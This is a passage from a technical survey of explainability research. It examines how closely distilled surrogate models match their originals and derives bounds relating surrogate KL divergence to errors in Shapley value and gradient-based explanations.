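Training did not find one. After 300 epochs, agreement on the training data was 78.95 percent. A run of 5,000 epochs without the usual penalty on large weights reached 83.3 percent, but the last 4,000 epochs added only about two points. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, lowered agreement.

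This is hard to reconcile with the geometric rate in the AutoGnothi theorem. If the first 300 epochs only halved the excess loss, 5,000 epochs at the same rate would divide it by about 100,000, which should leave very little disagreement. The comparison is rough, because agreement and loss are different measures and the learning rate changed during training, but the student seems to have settled somewhere other than the global minimum.

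### Starting closer to the teacher

Stanton and colleagues then initialized the student with a mix of the trained teacher's weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25 percent or less, the student ended in a separate valley of the loss surface and disagreed with the teacher on many training images. At 37.5 percent, agreement jumped to nearly 100 percent, and it stayed there for larger shares.

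Starting students from the same random weights as the teacher did not provide this benefit. These students agreed with the teacher on 77.1 percent of test images, compared with 77.2 percent for students started from unrelated random weights, and the divergences were 0.838 and 0.836 nats, respectively. Their internal activations were slightly more like the teacher's, but their outputs were no closer.

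In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) varied the distance between the student's starting weights and the teacher's. The teacher was an untrained network with random weights, and the student started from a mixture of those weights and fresh random ones. The student was then trained to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's outputs on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10.

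They mainly wanted to know whether the student's internal features became useful for classification, so they trained a simple linear classifier on those features. The results were similar as long as fresh weights made up no more than 60 percent of the mixture. With a larger share, the student learned more slowly and its features were worse. They also tracked the divergence itself, which training reduced less efficiently for students that started far from the teacher.

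The 60 percent limit is close to the one in the ResNet-20 experiment, where the student succeeded with 62.5 percent random weights and failed with 75 percent. This may be a coincidence, since the teachers, networks and measures of success were all different.

Starting close to the teacher did not guarantee a match either. In one experiment, Sarnthein and colleagues set the share of fresh weights in the student's starting point to about one part in ten billion. The student still moved a considerable distance and settled in a different local minimum, separated from the teacher by a ridge of higher loss. The teacher's weights were the global minimum, but they lay in a valley that was steep on one side and gentle on the other, and the student moved out along the gentle side. Sarnthein and colleagues do not know why such an asymmetric valley appears only near the teacher.

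### Measurements since 2025

The largest recent study, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text. It compared each student with two kinds of control. One was a network trained normally from the teacher's initial weights, but with the data in a different order. The other was a student whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. The study counted knowledge as transferred only if the student was significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were. Students often met this test, but the gain was frequently marginal and varied between datasets.

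Their students also learned from the true labels, which had a weight of at least 10 percent in the loss. A surrogate's loss has no such term, so these results may understate how closely a surrogate can match its original. They also found that a higher temperature reduced transfer, whereas a temperature of 4 had helped the students of ResNet-56 ensembles, so raising the temperature does not reliably help.

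When transfer was substantial, students gained more agreement on the teacher's wrong predictions than on its right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because a student may inherit harmful errors. It is closer to an advantage for explanation, since a surrogate should reproduce the mistakes we want to explain. Part of the asymmetry may come from the controls, because a control that is usually right already agrees with most of the teacher's correct predictions, which leaves less room for improvement on those.

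Other recent work on images also finds that students copy their teachers imperfectly. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with the same architecture as their teachers never reached full agreement. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-10 and found similar agreement in all four, although only some students gained accuracy from distillation. Students trained to match the teacher's internal features came closer to its output probabilities than students trained on the outputs. This is mildly encouraging for AutoGnothi, whose side network uses the original model's features, though as inputs rather than targets.

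For language models, the results depend heavily on the measure. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the text of students' and teachers' answers. Distillation brought students closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but closeness was only weakly correlated with the students' performance. *EGAD* (2026) used another language model, Gemini, to rate how similar in meaning the student's and teacher's outputs were. Neither measure is a divergence between probability distributions, so we can't compare the scores with a KL bound.

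*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that comparing next-token predictions gives only a local view, so it compares complete responses. If two models chose the same token 99 percent of the time, independently at each step, they would produce the same 100-token response only 37 percent of the time. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that large discrepancies can persist even in students that generalise well, and that their size depends on the transfer data and the optimisation procedure.

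### How well do surrogates handle missing patches?

Surrogates used for explanation must also handle images with hidden patches. Covert and colleagues compared masking methods on ImageNette, bone X-rays from the MURA dataset, and photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. For each method, they measured the KL divergence from the original model's prediction for the full image.

Five of their methods used the classifier without further training. Two of these blocked attention to the hidden patches, one before the softmax step and one after it. The other three zeroed the patches' pixels, zeroed their tokens, or replaced them with patches from other images. Covert and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on masked images, once with blocked attention and once with zeroed pixels. The two fine-tuned versions performed about equally well and had the lowest divergence at every number of hidden patches,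 so training on masked images mattered more than the masking method. The classifiers' accuracy showed a similar pattern.

This divergence is the surrogate loss for a single mask size, so it includes the loss floor and should rise as more patches are masked, even for a perfect surrogate. At any given mask size, the floor is the same for every method, so the gap between two curves is exactly the difference in their distance from the conditional average. The experiment shows that fine-tuning brings predictions closer to that average, but not how close, because nobody knows the floor for these images.

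Covert and colleagues chose the final surrogate by its accuracy on validation images for ImageNette and the pets, and by a related score for the X-rays. These criteria compare the surrogate with the true labels, so they can favour a version that corrects the original model's mistakes over one that reproduces them.

### AutoGnothi's surrogates

*Gnothi Seauton* also evaluates its surrogates by accuracy. The table shows the original model's accuracy on full inputs, then the accuracy of two surrogates on masked inputs, first a fully trained one built as in ViT Shapley and then AutoGnothi's side network. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the smallest and largest share of inputs on which the original model and AutoGnothi's side network could predict different classes, given their accuracies and assuming both were tested on the same examples.

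| Data and model | Original | Fully trained surrogate | AutoGnothi surrogate | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, ViT-tiny | 97.91% | 98.22% | 97.91% | 0–4.2% |
| ImageNette, ViT-small | 99.44% | 99.34% | 99.39% | 0.1–1.2% |
| ImageNette, ViT-base | 99.44% | 99.39% | 99.59% | 0.2–1.0% |
| ImageNette, ViT-large | 99.64% | 99.75% | 99.59% | 0.1–0.8% |
| MURA X-rays, ViT-base | 81.86% | 82.33% | 81.39% | 0.5–36.8% |
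| Pets, ViT-base | 94.69% | 94.69% | 94.22% | 0.5–11.1% |
| Yelp reviews, BERT-base | 90.10% | 94.90% | 92.80% | 2.7–17.1% |

The side networks reduce the number of trainable parameters by 97 percent on the pets and ImageNette, and by 92 to 93 percent on the X-rays and reviews, where they are wider. The accuracies are good evidence that a small side network can classify masked inputs about as well as a fully trained network, except on the reviews, where its accuracy is two points lower.

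However, a surrogate can match the original model's accuracy and still disagree with it on individual inputs. On ImageNette, both models are almost always right, so their predicted classes must almost always agree. On the X-rays, the two accuracies are within half a point of each other, but the models could still disagree on more than a third of the images. On the Yelp reviews, both surrogates are more accurate than the original, so they must disagree with it on some reviews. The fully trained surrogate is the most accurate and must disagree with the original on at least 4.8 percent of reviews. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

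The ImageNette accuracies are also surprisingly high for masked images. If the test masks followed the training rule, one image in 197 would be completely hidden, and a surrogate could correctly guess the class of only about a tenth of those. That would limit accuracy to about 99.54 percent, and any errors on images with only a few visible patches would lower it further. Three surrogates in the table exceed this limit. A small test sample could explain a slight excess, but it seems more likely that the test masks hid less than the training masks did. *Gnothi Seauton* does not specify which masks were used for these figures.

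The paper also plots classification performance against the number of hidden patches, using 100 ImageNette images per mask size and ten random masks per image. As more patches are hidden, AutoGnothi's surrogate loses less performance than the original classifier and about as much as the fully trained surrogate.

The tables don't include the KL divergence between the original model and its surrogate, a value of $\mu$, or a convergence curve, so we can't check the published bound against the experiments. Reporting the surrogate's validation loss would have supplied the divergence.

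### Does a wider side network help?

An appendix to *Gnothi Seauton* varies the width of the side network for ViT-base on ImageNette, but it reports scores only for the explainer. The insertion score is the average probability of the correct class as patches are added, most important first, and higher is better. The deletion score is the average probability of that class as patches are removed in the same order, and lower is better.

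| Numbers per token | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.989 | 0.869 |
| 192 | 0.986 | 0.785 |
| 96 | 0.987 | 0.795 |
| 48 | 0.972 | 0.620 |
| 24 | 0.952 | 0.555 |

The insertion scores fit the paper's explanation that very narrow networks lack capacity, but the narrowest network also has the best deletion score, which contradicts it. AutoGnothi computes both scores from a surrogate's outputs. If each explainer was paired with a surrogate of its own width, a narrow surrogate that gave lower probabilities to every masked image would lower both scores, regardless of the quality of the explanations. We therefore can't tell from the ablation how width affects the match between surrogate and original.

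### Step size, training length and starting point

None of these experiments varies the step size alone, so they give little evidence about its effect. Switching to Adam changed both the size and the direction of every step. In the ResNet-20 experiment, training for nearly seventeen times as many epochs raised agreement by only about four points.

The starting point had by far the largest effect. In the ResNet-20 experiment, it determined which loss basin the student ended up in, and students in the wrong basin did not leave it. The published bound does not describe this effect. In the bound, a bad start only adds to the initial loss, and further training removes the difference at a geometric rate.

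ViT Shapley's surrogate starts with the original model's weights, so on unmasked images it is a perfect copy until training on masked images changes it. AutoGnothi's side network can't start that way because its architecture is different, but it receives the original model's activations at every block. The ResNet students had neither advantage, so both surrogates may well match their originals more closely than the students did. Running AutoGnothi's surrogate on unmasked images would test this directly, because the loss floor there is zero and any divergence from the original model would be the surrogate's own error.

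## When does a small divergence guarantee a similar explanation?

If a surrogate's loss is low enough, its Shapley values must be close to those of a perfectly trained surrogate. The published theorems, in ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi, don't show this. They bound how far the explainer's scores are from the surrogate's Shapley values, but not how far those values are from the perfectly trained surrogate's. We derive the missing bound here, since it takes only about a page.

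### From nats to probabilities

Let $\varepsilon$ be the surrogate loss minus the loss floor. It equals the average KL divergence from the best possible output, the conditional average $m(x_s)$, to the surrogate's output $g(x_s)$.

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a difference in probability. If the divergence between two distributions is $D$, they cannot disagree about the probability of any event by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. If the event is "the class is $y$", squaring and averaging over inputs and masks gives

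$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[(g_y(x_s)-m_y(x_s))^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The root-mean-square error in the probability is therefore at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. An excess of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to 0.1. Reducing this bound tenfold requires reducing $\varepsilon$ a hundredfold.

### From probabilities to scores

For one input and one class, let $e(s)=g_y(x_s)-m_y(x_s)$ be the surrogate's error on each mask $s$. Shapley values are linear in the game, so the error in the scores, $\phi(g)-\phi(m)$, equals $\phi(e)$, the Shapley values of the error. *ShaplEIG* (2026) writes the linear map $\phi$ as a matrix with one row per feature and one column per mask. If a mask $s$ shows $k$ of the $d$ features, its column $a_s$ has entry $1/\big(k\binom dk\big)$ for each visible feature and $-1/\big((d-k)\binom dk\big)$ for each hidden one.

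We want the longest error vector $\phi(e)$ that a given root-mean-square error $r$ can produce. ViT Shapley's sampling rule gives each mask the probability $p(s)=1/\big((d+1)\binom dk\big)$. For any direction $u$ of length 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$u\cdot\phi(e)=\sum_s (u\cdot a_s)\,e(s)\ \le\ \sqrt{Q(u)}\;r,\qquad Q(u)=\sum_s\frac{(u\cdot a_s)^2}{p(s)}.$$

The largest value of $Q(u)$ is the constant we need, and we can find it in three steps:

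1. Take the direction in which all scores rise equally. The entries of $a_s$ add up to zero for every mask except the full one, where they add up to 1, and the empty one, where they add up to −1. Each of those masks has probability $1/(d+1)$, so $Q=2(d+1)/d$.
2. Add up $Q$ over $d$ perpendicular directions. The total is $\sum_s\|a_s\|^2/p(s)$. The masks of size $k$ contribute $(d+1)\big(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1{d-k}\big)$, leaving out any term with a zero denominator, so the total is $2(d+1)H_d$, where $H_d=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1d$.
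3. The remaining $d-1$ directions are those in which the scores' changes cancel out. Relabelling the features doesn't change $Q$, so $Q$ has the same value in all of them. Subtracting the first result from the second and dividing by $d-1$ gives that value.

It is the larger of the two, so

$$K_d^2=\frac{2(d+1)(dH_d-1)}{d(d-1)},\qquad \|\phi(g)-\phi(m)\|\ \le\ K_d\,r.$$

Squaring, averaging over inputs and applying Pinsker's inequality gives the guarantee

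$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\|\phi(g)-\phi(m)\|^2}\ \le\ K_d\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

For two features, $K_2^2=6$. In the running example, the correct Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are (0.4, 0). Suppose the surrogate returns 0.8 instead of 0.9 when only $x_1$ is visible, 0.6 instead of 0.5 when only $x_2$ is visible, and is otherwise exact. The surrogate's Shapley values are then (0.3, 0.1), so the error vector has length 0.141. Each of these two masks has probability 1/6, so the root-mean-square error is 0.0577, and $\sqrt6\times0.0577$ is also 0.141, which shows that no smaller constant would work. The bound computed from the KL divergence is a little higher, at 0.169, because Pinsker's inequality is not exact.

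The constant grows slowly with the number of features, from about 3.44 for 196 image patches to about 3.87 for 1,000 features. The argument uses only the surrogate's outputs on masked inputs. It would not work for explanations based on gradients, since two functions can have close values and very different slopes.

### How small must the divergence be?

Suppose ten of an image's 196 patches each score 0.1 and the rest score zero. The score vector then has length 0.316.

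| Excess $\varepsilon$ (nats) | Probability error, at most | Score error, at most | Share of vector's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.769 | 243% |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.243 | 77% |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.077 | 24% |
| 0.00017 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 10% |

Guaranteeing an error below 10 percent requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00017 nats. If the same total credit were spread evenly over 100 patches, the vector would be shorter, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be ten times smaller. A user who only wants to know which patches matter can accept a larger error. The ten patches still rank above the others if the error vector is shorter than 0.071, which requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00085 nats.

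These thresholds are hard to meet. In the distillation experiments by Stanton and colleagues, the lowest divergence between student and teacher was 0.052 nats, about 300 times the 10 percent threshold. Surrogates that start from the original model's weights or use its activations may reach a much lower divergence.

We cannot tell from a validation loss whether a surrogate meets this standard, because the loss includes the floor, which even a perfect surrogate would incur and which is unknown for photographs. The standard permits an excess of 0.00017 nats above the floor. With ten balanced classes and a near-certain classifier, the empty mask alone adds 0.012 nats to the floor, about 70 times that excess. A perfect surrogate would therefore fail a test that required its total loss to be below 0.00017 nats.

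Many surrogates will do better than this worst-case bound. If errors on different masks were independent, equally large and zero on average, most of them would cancel, and the score error for 196 patches would typically be 0.14 times the probability error instead of 3.44 times. The worst case requires the surrogate to consistently overestimate the output when one group of patches is visible and underestimate it when another is, especially on masks that show very few patches or nearly all of them. Such a bias is plausible because a surrogate that has learned the effect of strong features but not yet of weak ones would have it.

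The guarantee also holds only on average over images. At most one image in a hundred can have an error more than ten times the root-mean-square bound. With the 10 percent threshold in the example, an error that large is larger than the length of the whole score vector, so the scores for that image could be useless.

### The choice of masks

*FW-Shapley* (2025) trains a surrogate with the same loss. It draws masks uniformly at random because the sampling rule doesn't affect which surrogate is best. But the rule does affect how well a small loss limits errors in the scores. The scores must add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty masks, so errors on those two masks can affect the scores greatly.

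ViT Shapley's rule draws the fully masked image and the fully unmasked image with probability 1/197 each. If a rule instead showed each patch with probability one half, these two images would each have probability $2^{-196}$, and the first step of the derivation would give a constant of at least $3\times10^{28}$. A surrogate could then be wrong about every unmasked image without any visible effect on its loss. Readers therefore need to know the mask distribution before they can infer from a surrogate's loss how accurate the explanations are.

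This dependence disappears under the stronger assumption that the surrogate's error is at most $\delta$ on every mask. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, so it can be off by at most $2\delta$. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which pieces of context to keep, proves a bound of this form, with an extra term for sampling error. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives the corresponding constant for the whole vector as $2\sqrt d$, which is 28 for 196 patches. The derivation above also applies, because an error of at most $\delta$ on every mask has a root mean square of at most $\delta$, and it gives a tighter bound of $3.44\,\delta$ for the vector.

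The difficulty is in justifying the assumption. Training minimises an average over masks, and nobody can check $2^{196}$ of them.

### Close to which explanation?

The guarantee applies only when the surrogate's scores are compared with the Shapley values of the conditional average $m$, not with scores obtained by removing features from $f$ in some other way. In the copied-feature example, a surrogate with $\varepsilon=0$ gives scores 0.283 away from the interventional ones, and further training cannot bring them closer.

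Lin and colleagues prove a related result about two models that both receive full inputs. If their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ on every realistic input, their conditional averages also differ by at most $\delta$ for every mask. For interventional averages or a fixed baseline, the two models must also agree on the unrealistic inputs that those methods create, which a divergence measured on ordinary data does not cover.

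### The explainer's own error

The explainer produces the scores that a user sees, and it adds its own error. Its training loss $\mathcal L_{\exp}$ uses masks that show at least one patch and hide at least one. For each mask, the loss takes the change in the surrogate's output relative to the empty mask, subtracts the sum of the visible patches' scores, and squares the result. A final adjustment adds the same amount to every score so that they sum to the right total.

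Covert and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big\|\phi_\theta(x,y)-\phi(g)\big\|\ \le\ \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\big(\mathcal L_{\exp}(\theta)-\mathcal L^\star_{\exp}\big)},$$

where $\mathcal L^\star_{\exp}$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. This is Theorem 1 in the ViT Shapley paper, and *Gnothi Seauton* repeats it as Theorem 2.

The proof works with one input and class at a time. Among all score vectors with the right total, the exact Shapley values have the lowest loss. Now change them by a vector $h$ whose entries add up to zero. The loss rises by $\mathbb E_s[(s\cdot h)^2]$, which equals $\|h\|^2$ times the probability that a mask shows one given patch and hides another. Under the explainer's mask distribution, that probability is $1/(2H_{d-1})$. Rearranging gives

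$$\|h\|^2=2H_{d-1}\times(\text{rise in loss}).$$

Averaging over inputs then gives the theorem, since the average length of a set of vectors can't exceed their root-mean-square length.

Strong convexity holds here because the unknowns are the scores. Any change to the scores that keeps their total fixed must raise some patch's score relative to another's, and this is detectable using masks that show one of those patches and hide the other.

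Covert and colleagues derive their bound from a general inequality for strongly convex functions and describe it as loose. Direct calculation shows that the squared version is exact for any explainer whose attributions sum to the right total. In the running example, an explainer that returns (0.3, 0.1) instead of (0.4, 0) has an excess loss of 0.01, and the formula gives $\sqrt{0.02}=0.141$, which is the actual distance. The bound is loose only when the explainer is more accurate on some inputs than on others.

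A more serious practical problem, also mentioned by Covert and colleagues, is that $\mathcal L^\star_{\exp}$ is unknown. It is above zero whenever patches interact, because a sum of scores cannot reproduce the surrogate's output on every mask. Validation losses can still rank explainers, since the unknown minimum is the same for all of them. In an ablation on ImageNette, the losses ranged from 4.309 to 4.332. The explainer with the lowest loss was the most accurate, but the losses do not measure how close it came to the exact values. A direct comparison provides better evidence, with ViT Shapley's explainer about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 model evaluations.

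Like the surrogate theorem, this theorem does not compare networks of different sizes, although *Gnothi Seauton* presents it as a guarantee that a small side-tuned explainer can match a fully trained one.

### The whole chain

The triangle inequality joins the two errors. Writing $\Delta$ for the explainer's excess loss, we have

$$\mathbb{E}\big\|\phi_\theta-\phi(m)\big\|\ \le\ \underbrace{\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,\Delta}}_{\text{explainer}}+\underbrace{K_d\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}}_{\text{surrogate}}.$$

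For 196 patches, the first term is $3.42\sqrt\Delta$ and the second is $2.43\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.0001, the scores would be off by at most 0.059 on average, or 19 percent of the vector's length in the ten-patch example.

We can now put the step size, the number of updates and the starting point back in. If the surrogate loss satisfies the PL condition along the training path, and training uses plain gradient descent with a small enough step, then

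$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \big(\mathcal L^\star-\mathcal L_{\text{floor}}\big)+(1-\mu\alpha)^t\big(\mathcal L(\beta_0)-\mathcal L^\star\big).$$

Substituting this into the chain gives the kind of guarantee that AutoGnothi's two theorems were meant to provide together. The guarantee's surrogate term stops shrinking once the remaining error comes from the side network's limited capacity. Until then, because of the square root, the bound on the scores needs twice as many updates as the bound on the loss to shrink by the same factor. The PL condition remains unproven for AutoGnothi's network.

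One way to shorten the chain is to drop the surrogate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the explainer on a single sampled value for each mask instead of a learned model's output. With a squared loss, random noise in the targets doesn't move the minimum if it averages to zero, so the $\varepsilon$ term disappears. This would not work for the conditional averages of images, because photographs almost never share patches.

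### A linear surrogate for graph networks

A bound for a different kind of surrogate shows what goes wrong when training and explanation use different inputs. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) introduces DnX, a method for explaining graph neural networks, which classify each node in a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. DnX trains a linear surrogate that computes a node's class scores by adding up weighted features from the nodes around it. It then looks for node weights, summing to 1, that preserve the surrogate's class scores as well as possible. A faster version, FastDnX, reads each node's contribution directly from the surrogate's sum.

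The measure of faithfulness comes from *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022). It uses the part of the graph around a node, along with several slightly perturbed copies. Applying the explanation to each copy $G$ gives a weighted graph $t(G)$, in which unimportant nodes count for less. The explanation's unfaithfulness is the average distance between the model's outputs on $G$ and on $t(G)$.

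Pereira and colleagues first bound this quantity for the surrogate $g$. That bound, which we can call $B$, depends on the surrogate's weights, the node features and how much the explanation changes the connections. They then prove that the unfaithfulness to the original model $f$ is at most $B+2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ here stands for the distillation error and not the step size. The proof adds and subtracts the surrogate's outputs:

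$$f(G)-f(t(G))=\underbrace{[f(G)-g(G)]}_{\le\,\alpha}+\underbrace{[g(G)-g(t(G))]}_{\le\,B\text{ on average}}+\underbrace{[g(t(G))-f(t(G))]}_{\le\,\alpha}.$$

The argument ends by applying the triangle inequality and averaging over the copies. It is simple and correct, and unlike the Shapley bound, it concerns how the original model responds to a change in its input.

However, the first bracket requires the two models to agree within $\alpha$ on the perturbed graphs, and the last requires them to agree on the graphs weighted by the explanation. DnX trains the surrogate only on the original graph, so the surrogate's training error cannot be used as $\alpha$.

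A small example shows how much the two errors can differ. Suppose a node and its neighbour share a distinctive feature. The original model relies on the neighbour and the surrogate on the node itself, and both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, so the training error is zero. If an explanation removes the neighbour, the surrogate's output stays the same, but the original model's probability for class 1 might fall to 0.1, a distance of 1.13 between the two models' probability vectors. Using the training error as $\alpha$ would still give a bound of zero.

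This is a practical concern for DnX because its node weights add up to 1. If ten nodes are equally important, each has a weight of 0.1, and applying those weights directly shrinks every feature to a tenth of its usual size. Neither model was trained on a graph like that. ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi handle this better because they train their surrogates on the same kind of masked inputs that the explanations use.

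Tests of DnX included two networks of Bitcoin traders for which experts had supplied the correct explanations. When explanations could draw on nodes up to three steps away, 95.8 and 94.8 percent of DnX's top three nodes were correct on these networks, compared with 81.5 and 82.4 percent for the best competing methods. FastDnX was usually the most accurate method on four of six synthetic datasets, and on the Bitcoin data it ran more than 40,000 times faster than one competitor.

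But these results give little support to the theorem's link between distillation and faithfulness. On the synthetic dataset BA-Community, the surrogate agreed with the original model on only 86.6 percent of nodes, the lowest figure for that architecture, yet both versions of DnX beat the earlier methods. Pereira and colleagues explain that the surrogate could still distinguish the planted patterns from the background, which was enough for this benchmark. They also tried a baseline that used only the graph's connections, not the model, and it would have ranked first on all six synthetic datasets for that architecture. Explanation accuracy on these datasets therefore measures how well a method finds the planted pattern, whether or not the model uses it.

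### A surrogate for power grids

The published work closest to the full chain comes from electrical engineering. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for carbon emissions among the generators and consumers on a grid. These are the players, and a team's value is the total emissions when only its members take part. Calculating that value requires solving an optimisation problem for every team, so the paper's method, SurroShap, trains a neural network to predict it.

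Their bound also has two terms. One is the error from sampling a limited number of teams, and the other comes from the surrogate. For each player $i$, let $b_i$ be the surrogate's average error over the sampled teams that include $i$. With many samples and $n$ players, their expression for the surrogate's contribution simplifies to

$$H_{n-1}\,\big\|b-\bar b\big\|,$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of the $b_i$, subtracted from each of them. If the surrogate overestimates every team's emissions by the same amount, the error cancels. Errors matter when they depend on who is in the team, which is the same kind of bias that produces the worst case for image patches.

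Feng and colleagues guarantee accuracy only for allocations averaged over many hours. The surrogate's bias can vary from hour to hour, and its overall test error does not show the bias in any given hour. Their bounds on the relative error are 0.37 percent for a grid with 26 players, 0.41 percent for one with 171, and 2.22 percent for a model of the Texas grid with 1,951. On the smallest grid, they could also compute exact Shapley values and measure the actual error. It was 0.17 percent when averaged over two weeks of hourly allocations, which is within the bound, but 0.64 percent for a single hour, which is above it. The bounds are partly empirical because they rely on test-set errors and on a curve fitted to the sampling error.

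SurroShap's error can be measured directly because solving the optimisation problem gives the exact value for any team, which also makes the loss floor zero. Feng and colleagues measured the error on a million test cases for each grid. Image surrogates lack this advantage because the correct target for a masked photograph is an average over images that nobody has.

Averaging would also help with images. For a fixed mask and class, the average of $m_y(x_s)$ over all images equals the average of $f_y(x)$, so we can measure the surrogate's average bias without knowing the floor. This would bound the error in a patch position's average score across a dataset. A monthly emissions bill is the same kind of average, but explaining why a model classified one X-ray as abnormal requires the scores for that image.

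## When can two models agree and still need different explanations?

Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so a small enough divergence can keep them accurate. Other explanations depend on how steeply the output changes at a single point, or on the internal steps that produce it. Two models can differ in both of these even when their outputs are nearly the same.

### Close outputs, different slopes

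Gradient explanations score each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Take any function $f$ of one number $x$, and let

$$g(x)=f(x)+\delta\sin(x/\delta^2).$$

The two functions never differ by more than $\delta$. But the added term, $\delta\sin(x/\delta^2)$, has slope $\cos(x/\delta^2)/\delta$, so their slopes differ by up to $1/\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, the outputs differ by at most 0.01 and the slopes by up to 100. A smaller $\delta$ brings the outputs closer but moves the slopes further apart, so no bound on the difference in outputs alone can limit the error in the slopes.

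Suppose $f$ gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 for every $x$. The average KL divergence from $f$ to $g$ is about 0.0001 nats, which is below the 0.00017 nats that guaranteed accurate Shapley values in the ten-patch example. Yet the slope of $f$ is zero everywhere, while the slope of $g$ oscillates between −100 and 100, changing sign every 0.0003 units.

Averaging slopes over a longer stretch only partly helps. Integrated gradients, an explanation method, follows a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's total change by its average slope along the line. With one feature, the score is the difference between the outputs at the two ends, so the sine term can change it by at most $2\delta$. With two features, this bound no longer holds. For example, suppose we add $0.01\sin(100(x_1-x_2))$ to a model and explain the input (1, 1) from the baseline (0, 0). The extra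 term is zero along the whole line, but its slopes there are 100 × 0.01 = 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so the two scores change by 1 and −1. Shapley values with the same baseline use only the outputs at the four corners of the square, so they change by at most 0.02.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define an explanation gap between a network $f$ and a surrogate $\tilde f$ as the squared difference between their gradients, added up over the data:

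$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int_{\mathcal X}\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx.$$

Some explanation methods have implicit surrogates, which nobody trains. For example, gradient maps of images tend to look grainy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. That average is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, so the cleaner map describes the blurred network.

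If we split the difference between the two functions into waves of different frequencies, the average squared difference in slope weights each wave by the square of its frequency. In the sine example, the average squared difference in output is only 0.00005, but the wave has a frequency of 10,000, so the average squared difference in slope is 0.00005 × 10,000² = 5,000.

The blurred networks are implicit, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy for the gap, the average spatial frequency of each explanation map, which is higher for grainier maps. They record how far each method shifts this average from the raw gradient's. For a convolutional network trained on ImageNette, the raw gradient had an average frequency of 0.390 (in units of one ten-thousandth). SmoothGrad shifted it by 0.104 and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer, by 0.097, but integrated gradients shifted it by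 only 0.007. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad's shift was 0.017 for a ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

The proxy can miss a large gap because it doesn't change when a map shifts sideways, a property Mehrpanah and colleagues consider an advantage. If all of a map's highlights moved from a dog to the grass beside it, the measured gap would be zero. The proxy measures how much detail a method removes, but gives little indication of whether the remaining detail is in the right place.

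### Limiting the smoothness of both models

The sine example needs a very rapid wiggle, so one reply is to rule such wiggles out. Suppose that two functions differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere and that the slope of their difference changes at a rate of at most $B$. Comparing the difference at $x+r$ and $x-r$ gives

$$|f'(x)-g'(x)|\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{r}+\frac{Br}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest when $r=\sqrt{2\delta/B}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\delta B}$. If each function's slope changes at a rate of at most 1, then $B=2$, and outputs within 0.01 of each other guarantee slopes within 0.2 of each other. Reducing the slope error to 0.02 requires outputs within 0.0001. In the sine example, $B$ is a million, so the bound on the slope difference is 141, which is too large to be useful.

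This guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps at zero, so no finite $B$ exists. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with a rounded version of ReLU. The average frequency of the raw gradient map fell from 0.390 to 0.202, and SmoothGrad then changed it by only 0.005. Rounding makes $B$ finite but not necessarily small, because the weights of a deep network can multiply curvature from layer to layer.

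The guarantee also needs a limit on the difference between the two models at every point within a distance $r$ of the input, in every direction whose slope we want to know. A KL bound limits only an average over realistic inputs. Most small changes to an image's individual pixels produce images that a camera would not, so the bound may not limit how much the models differ on them.

### Directions in which the data never vary

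A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which are far from independent because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Researchers often picture realistic images as a thin curved surface inside the space of all possible images. Training fixes a model's output on this surface but puts almost no constraint on how quickly the output changes as an image moves off it.

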